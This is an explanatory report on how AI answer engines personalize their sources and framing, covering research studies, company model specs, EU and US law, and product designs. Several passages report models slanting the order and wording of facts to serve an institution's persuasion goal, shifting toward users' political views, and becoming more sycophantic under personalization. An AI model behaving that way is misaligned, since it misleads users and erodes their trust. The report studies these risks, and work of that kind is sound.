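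The floor can't be identical for all users, either. Every model named prescription drugs less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents, so naming them equally often isn't clearly right, although a model could name a drug and explain why doctors don't recommend it at that age. Pregnancy changes the advice too. Age and pregnancy are missing facts in the sense above, so the rule works only once the engine knows which question the person is asking.

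Order is a harder problem, because it can change which facts a person reads before stopping. Suppose Ana and Ben get the same six facts, three for a claim and three against, and each fact doubles or halves the odds. Someone who reads all six ends at 50%. If the engine shows each of them the facts for their own side first, and each stops after two, Ana ends at 80% and Ben at 20%, even though an audit would find that their sources were identical.

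Models can change the order of facts to serve a goal. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model set-ups six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a summary. The instructions were either neutral or came with the goal of an institution that wanted the reader to agree, for example to a financial product. The institution's goal had almost no effect on which facts the models included. Even in the most affected model, the balance shifted by the equivalent of one fact in about every eleven answers. But all 12 set-ups moved the favourable facts forward. In DeepSeek v4 with extended reasoning, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 17 points, compared with 6 points in GPT-5.4. The wording also changed, so that a maximum cost of $8,900, for instance, might become "just $8,900". Because the goal was the institution's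 and unrelated to the reader's beliefs, the experiment shows how much slanting is still possible under the rule, but not how engines use what they remember about users.

Presentation can also change what people decide. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the experiment on investment decisions, 59.2% of participants reconsidered their ranking of three stocks when the AI framed the evidence around their circumstances and values, up from 35.0%. They felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Matching the AI's manner to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their choices. A friendlier or plainer style therefore looks fairly safe, but tailored framing does not. The stocks had no correct order, though, and people may be harder to sway on questions of fact.

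*VISA* (2026), a method for adapting answers to a user's values, shows how hard it is to write the rule down. The model must not change the core advice, but its instructions are to put the points that match the user's values first and to turn "risky" into "bold" for someone who enjoys excitement. A reader who learns that an investment is bold may not realize that it is risky. The model also must not delete a fact "if it is critical", but somebody still has to decide which facts are critical. A stricter rule would fix the order and strength of the claims for everyone, and let only vocabulary, length and tone vary.

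### When people dispute the facts

If a Republican and a Democrat both ask whether fraud will decide an election, they are asking the same question, so an engine that chose their sources by party would be matching the sources to their beliefs.

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with language models playing users of various political views, who discussed election integrity, immigration and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots recommended ideologically different news sources to different users, expressed different confidence in the same facts, and moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. These effects look much larger than those Hagar found with one stored sentence about the user's party, or those the Princeton audit found when real users turned memory on. A whole conversation probably reveals more about a user than a stored label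 does. The effect was also strongest for users with extreme views, who may be rarer in real life than in the test.

To give both voters the same facts, somebody first has to say what the facts are. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, offer a useful starting point. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree. They then describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives:

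- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes on whichever perspective it receives.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If both voters asked about election fraud, an Overton-pluralistic engine would give them the same answer, which would set out the competing views. A steerable engine could give each voter their own side's account. If 30% of the public expected fraud to decide the election, a distributional engine would tell 30% of users that it will, whatever their party. That suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but each voter would see only one view, chosen at random.

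Only the Overton design shows everyone the same evidence, but it counts a claim with very poor evidence as "reasonable" if enough people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the danger of false balance and suggest showing how much support each answer has. An engine could go further and apply popularity and evidence to different questions. Popularity is a sensible standard for whether a state should allow postal voting, which depends on values, but only evidence should count for whether fraud changed a result. The answer should still include a popular false claim along with the evidence against it, because both the voters who believe the claim and those who will have to argue with them need to see that evidence.

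Researchers have since worked least on the Overton design, which gives everyone the same answer. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) made 38 classifications of 29 papers that met strict criteria: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and only four Overton. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to include many perspectives in its answer, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to merge their views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models that covered more of the reasonable views tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality, so a bland centrist answer is no substitute for one that covers those views.

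Researchers also disagree about whether personalization is a kind of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism, because the model adopts one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because predicting what one person prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many. Their distinction is better for sources, because an engine that showed users only their own side's pages could cover every view without any user seeing more than one.

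Google Maps has used both designs for the same gulf. After the US government renamed the Gulf of Mexico, Google announced in *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* that Maps would show "Gulf of America" to people in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to people in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. On phones, Google determines the country from the SIM card, the network and the locale setting. On the web, it uses the region chosen in the user's Search settings, or the device's location if they haven't chosen one.

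The user's country passes the missing-fact test if the question is what their own government calls the gulf. It fails if the question is what people call it, because the answer everywhere is that they disagree. Users in the United States and Mexico, the two countries with the most at stake, don't see that disagreement on their maps. Elsewhere, NPR reported, the label reads "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)", which isn't entirely neutral either, since one name has to come first.

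### A banned newspaper and a health fear

Another user has asked never to see a certain newspaper. The engine should obey, but a ban affects the evidence more than a preference for one paper does, because it may remove the only report of a story. It is also not obvious what obeying requires, since another outlet may repeat the banned paper's investigation and give the user the same evidence under a different name. It would be worse for the engine to use the banned paper's facts without citing it, because the user would be relying on the paper without knowing.

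A better solution is to leave out the excluded outlet but add a line saying that it had a relevant page. The user can then lift the ban for one question. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalization, also recommends letting users override or reset what a system has learned about them.

A person with a health fear is the most difficult case. Suppose someone has asked about headaches and then about brain tumours. When they later ask about tiredness, an engine with memory might add tumours to its search and find pages that seem to confirm the fear. Medical history, such as three weeks of headaches, does affect the correct answer, so adding tumours can look like supplying a missing fact. But being afraid of a tumour doesn't change the answer, so the engine should use the symptoms in its search and leave out the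 fear.

Showing everyone the same pages would not solve this problem. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low anxiety felt relieved. It also describes AI Overview and Perplexity answers about the complications of a medical procedure that could have made a worried person needlessly more anxious.

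An engine that recognized the fear could begin with how rare the disease is, though that would still tailor the order of the facts to one reader. Unlike the order that misled Ana and Ben, this one would challenge what the user already believes. But if the engine guessed wrong, it could reassure someone who was ill. It would be safer to begin every such answer with how common the disease is and which signs are reason to see a doctor.

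*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is one person's account of using ChatGPT for three years while living with panic attacks. The writer had previously relied on search engines. With ChatGPT, they felt less caught in the cycle of looking up illnesses, comparing them with bodily sensations and growing more anxious. A counsellor worried that the AI would agree too readily. On one occasion ChatGPT blamed a bad spell on sedating medication, darkness and travel anxiety, and fitted each new detail into the same explanation. That may well have been right, but an engine that fits every new symptom into a reassuring account is confirming a belief, just as one that feeds a fear does.

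### Bounds on personalization

The best-known proposal for limits on personalisation comes from *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024). It has three tiers, and no tier may break the rules of the one above. The law comes first and forbids some things, such as incitement to genocide. Each company then sets its own limits, for instance on whether its model may adopt far-right or far-left values. Within those limits, users can adapt what they like, such as reading difficulty and style.

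Kirk and colleagues' scheme deals mainly with what a model may produce. An engine that picked sources by guessing people's politics could use only lawful, respectable pages, so the law would restrict it little and each company would decide for itself. Kirk and colleagues do list narrow information diets and polarization among the risks. They also say that systems that infer traits are more likely to profile people and invade their privacy, but that explicit ratings from users do more to reinforce selection biases, which complicates the case for stated preferences.

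In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared personalized and ordinary models without knowing which was which. They viewed systems that ask for preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Training a model on each person's own ratings worked only slightly better than training it on everyone's combined ratings. Both kinds of training made the model more sycophantic, and people rewarded that in the short term, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to where the limits on personalization should be.

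Some risks don't come from personalization. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a model every day for five days. How competent and useful they found it, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use, whether or not it was personalized.

Other work has tried to protect the facts directly. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that information about a user can distort a model's factual answers, because the model's internal representations mix the two, and proposes a method that restrains personalization when it interferes with facts. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models give different demographic groups the same facts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes that a system satisfy users' preferences as far as possible, provided that they still see diverse views. The strength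 of that limit depends on how much diversity the system must preserve, and whoever sets the minimum also has to decide which views count towards it.

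## What do companies, laws and product designs do about it now?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules on how their models should handle contested topics. These rules mainly cover the content of answers and don't specify whether two people who ask the same question should get the same sources. European law goes further, though its strictest duties don't apply to ChatGPT until January 2027. American law requires very little. Several product designs could help, but each has a drawback.

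### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to keep the facts the same however a user worded an objective question, and to describe significant views fairly on contested subjects. A model could follow both rules and still cite Fox News to one person and The New York Times to another.

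OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the five values that the new version is organized around: models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and transparent, help people act for themselves, and take care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants.

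According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new guidance is that models should use what they know about a user, but should not overgeneralize from it, override the details of a request or give away private information. Where possible, they should work the information in silently or naturally. Silence makes sense for restaurant suggestions, since most users don't need to hear about their diet before the list. But if a model silently uses a memory to choose news sources, the reader can't tell that it affected the choice.

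In another new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That counts against guessing a voter's party and choosing articles to match. The passage is about following instructions, though, so OpenAI may not have had the choice of sources in mind.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, so that style can follow users' preferences. This fits the idea of keeping the facts the same for everyone and letting the presentation vary. But the Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Before the revision, OpenAI measured compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates cover everything from safety to tone, so they are weak evidence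 of whether a model gave different users the same facts.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic also asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites, a rule about source quality that Claude could apply equally well whether it shows everyone the same sources or shows each user different ones.

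Under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should give several points of view on political subjects unless the user requests a particular one. Venkatachary says Google answers general questions without personal data, which is closer to a rule about sources. But this is a feature of one system, and Google could change it. People who connect Gmail and Photos also let Google use them in News.

### What European law requires

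The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties apply only after the European Commission, which enforces them, designates a service. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

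Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* notes that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in this tier, which then had 28 services, so other chatbots such as Claude and Perplexity were not in it. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been in it since 2023, and AI Overviews and AI Mode are features of Google Search.

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose or rank the information that people see. This explanation must be in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change those parameters. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. In EU law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about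 a person, such as their interests. Using a stored note that someone likes a certain newspaper would probably count as profiling.

It is less clear whether these articles cover how an answer engine picks its sources. The DSA's definition of a recommender system includes systems that order information in response to a search, which sounds like an answer engine. But the definition refers to systems that online platforms use, and the Act treats platforms and search engines as separate categories. Article 27 also mentions only platforms, although Article 38 mentions search engines too and refers back to Article 27.

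Even if Article 38 applies in full, it requires companies to offer an option without profiling but lets them choose the default. People who never look for the option will keep getting personalized sources. Those who choose it may still get different pages from one another, because results also vary by chance and with the wording of the question.

The duty to assess risks may matter more. Article 34 requires a designated service to examine how its design could harm elections, public debate or media pluralism, among other things, and Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They are mainly concerned with whether publishers remain visible, but the effect of memory on which political sources users see would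 belong in the same assessment. The company assesses its own risks, so the duty's effect depends heavily on the independent audits that the Act also requires.

The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If it doesn't, ChatGPT could give someone a one-sided account of an election from the model's own knowledge, and the rules for its searches wouldn't apply.

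Article 40 could help fill the biggest gap in the evidence, which is how memory affects the sources shown in real accounts. It lets researchers vetted by regulators request a company's internal data to study these risks. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could make a similar request to OpenAI to find out how often memories end up in search queries about politics, and which sources result. Article 40 also gives unvetted researchers a right to publicly accessible data on the service, but that is less useful here because a personalized answer normally appears only to the person who asked.

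Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, could make different engines' sources more alike. In July 2026 the Commission decided under the act that Google must share search data with rivals, and Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive it. The decision is meant to promote competition, but engines that learn from the same data may start to favour the same pages.

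### What binds engines in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Articles 27, 38 or 40. Senators introduced a similar bill, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, in 2019 and again in 2021, but it didn't become law either time. It would have required large platforms to tell people when an algorithm used data they hadn't expressly provided for that purpose, and to let them switch to a version that didn't use such data.

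The Federal Trade Commission can still act against deceptive practices under general consumer law, so a company that promised unpersonalized answers and then used saved memories about its users would be taking a legal risk. Some states also let residents opt out of profiling, but usually only for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as those about loans or jobs. Choosing which news articles to show is unlikely to qualify.

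A law that told engines which sources to show would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. The majority said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. An engine that picked sources only to match a reader's past clicks might therefore have weaker protection than one that picked them for quality, though the Court has not decided that.

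The government has more freedom as a customer. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order does not cover the public versions of the same products.

### A fixed collection of sources

The simplest way to give people common sources is to have the engine search a small, vetted collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service is government-funded but editorially independent. Icelanders were due to vote on August 29, 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU, and the researchers ran the test before the service reopened to the public.

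They generated 287 questions that covered the debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice. One answer drew only on about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. The other used open web search, with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs and partisan sites. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, judged 449 of the answers and could also flag individual sources.

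| | Expert archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| *Only answers that addressed the question:* | | |
| Factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Sources relevant | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The archive's main weakness was coverage. Of 179 questions that reviewers judged in both versions, the model answered 82 only with web search and 8 only with the archive. When the archive had nothing on a question, the model usually reported that. Einarsson and colleagues think this is close to what a public service should do, and recommend enlarging the archive instead of making the model rely on it less.

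The two figures for flagged sources are not comparable. Editors had already vetted the archive, so reviewers could flag its articles only as outdated, but they could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Most flags also came from a single reviewer. Still, 35% is high on its own, and 87 of the 110 flags on web pages marked them as untrustworthy. Answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others, so an ordinary reader would have had little warning.

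In a separate test, listing trusted sites in the instructions for the model's web-search version raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. A company that wanted everyone to see certain sources would probably have to build them into the search itself.

The separate test also produced a quite different mix of outlets from the main one, although it used the same model and questions and nearly the same instructions. RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, was never cited in the main test but was cited 50 times in each half of the separate one. The two tests ran a few days apart and collected citations in different formats. If changes that small can remove a country's main broadcaster from the citations, a company that promises common sources will have to keep checking that it provides them.

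A curated collection also needs constant upkeep, and this one had not changed in 13 years. Curation gives a lot of power to whoever maintains the collection, which Einarsson and colleagues consider uncomfortable for a public body. They didn't test whether people who use the archive end up with more knowledge in common. The closest evidence on learning comes from the BallotBot trial in California.

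### Letting users steer

Giving people more control over their sources seems to avoid the problem of who chooses them. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such control, using data they collected from 102 Americans in late 2021. Participants used a system that recommended political news from 41 outlets, each rated from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). Half could only vote articles up or down. The others also had sliders that showed the topics of their recommendations and the political leaning within each topic, and let them change both.

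The researchers measured the recommended articles' extremeness, meaning their average distance from the centre, and their diversity, meaning how evenly they were spread across the five ratings. A list with two articles at each rating has an extremeness of 1.2 and the maximum diversity of 1, while a list of ten centrist articles scores 0 on both. The two measures can also move in opposite directions.

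Participants in the study fell into three groups by how extreme their recommendations were at the start. In the middle and most extreme groups, people with sliders reduced extremeness by about 0.4, while people without them changed little. In the mildest group, extremeness rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without. Diversity fell by about the same amount with sliders (0.17) as without (0.16). People used the sliders to get closer to what they liked, which for many was a narrower and more moderate selection.

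The evidence is weak. Each of the three groups had only about 17 people with sliders, and none of the differences between people with and without sliders would remain statistically significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. Sessions lasted about an hour, and participants were reading a news feed, where they could see each article and its headline. In an answer engine, users would see the sliders' effect only indirectly, through a rewritten answer.

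People who had sliders also enjoyed the system less. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a simpler control that lets users limit a search to certain sites or kinds of source before they ask, though they say they have not tested the idea. Google's Preferred Sources already does something similar, but it favours chosen sites without excluding the rest.

### Showing memory and switching it off

ChatGPT has a panel that may list the memories used for an answer, and Google has a link to unpersonalized results. Both show people that something about them may have affected their results, but a reader who learns that ChatGPT used a memory about their job still doesn't know which articles they would have got without it.

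Liu and colleagues have some evidence that showing people the actual effect works better than a general notice would. Participants without sliders first agreed that they had seen politically diverse articles, but they agreed much less after seeing a chart of the articles' ratings. An answer engine could similarly show a chart of the cited outlets' leanings, or the personalized and unpersonalized source lists side by side.

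The side-by-side version has a serious problem, because sources also change by chance. In Grossman and colleagues' audit, about four pages in ten changed between two identical requests to Gemini. Someone who pressed a button for the unpersonalized answer would see about four new pages in ten and naturally blame their saved memories, even if the memories had no effect. A reader who knows that sources vary at random could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real effect.

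An engine could reduce this noise by reusing the same queries and search results for both answers wherever the memory hadn't changed them. It could also run each version several times and mark only the pages that consistently appear in one version but not the other. Either approach takes more computing, so companies might offer it only on news, health and politics. A button takes less computing and works for people who already suspect a problem, but most people will never press it.

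### Common sources first

An engine could give everyone the same few sources and add tailored ones below. If each answer to a public question cited four common pages and two tailored ones, two users with no tailored pages in common would still share four of eight distinct pages, a Jaccard index of 0.5. That minimum is slightly higher than the 0.46 that Gemini averaged for identical queries in Grossman and colleagues' audit. With five common pages and one tailored page, the minimum would rise to 5/7, or 0.71.

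If the model wrote one answer from all six listed pages, the two tailored ones could still affect what the answer emphasized. It would be safer to write the main answer from the common pages alone and put anything from the tailored ones in a separate, labelled paragraph.

To do this, the engine would have to store a list of sources for each question and recognize different wordings of the question, including slanted ones. Stored lists go out of date, as the Icelandic archive did. A breaking story would need a new list every few minutes, and people who asked before and after an update would still see different sources. The evidence for the idea is indirect. The closest test, of Yousefi and colleagues' factual floor, had mixed results and covered the facts in an answer, not its sources.

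### No guessing about politics

A company could also promise not to use its guesses about a user's politics when answering civic questions, such as those about elections, laws and public officials. Users would lose little, because a person's party rarely changes the correct answer, and they could still ask for conservative or progressive sources.

If the promise covered only a user's stored political party, it would miss most of the effect that Hagar measured, because a stored favourite publisher changed the citations far more than a stored party did. An engine could ignore "Republican" and still use "likes Fox News", which was the stronger cue. The promise would therefore also need to cover inferred tastes in news, and perhaps the political content of earlier chats, which seems to have influenced the chatbots in *AI Pandering*.

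Companies also shouldn't rely on telling the model to disregard what it knows about the user. In the Icelandic test, instructions had only a weak effect on the choice of sources, and a model that has read a memory may use it anyway. Withholding memories from both the model and the search is more dependable when a question is civic. Google does a version of this by separating general questions from personal ones. The engine would have to recognize civic questions, and it would sometimes withhold something useful, such as a voter's party registration when they ask whether they can vote in a primary. In that case, it could ask the voter for the information.

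Outsiders could check whether a company kept such a promise by repeatedly asking the same civic questions from accounts with opposing political histories and seeing whether the sources differed along party lines. OpenAI could run this test on ChatGPT for the risk assessment the DSA requires, and the independent auditors could repeat it.
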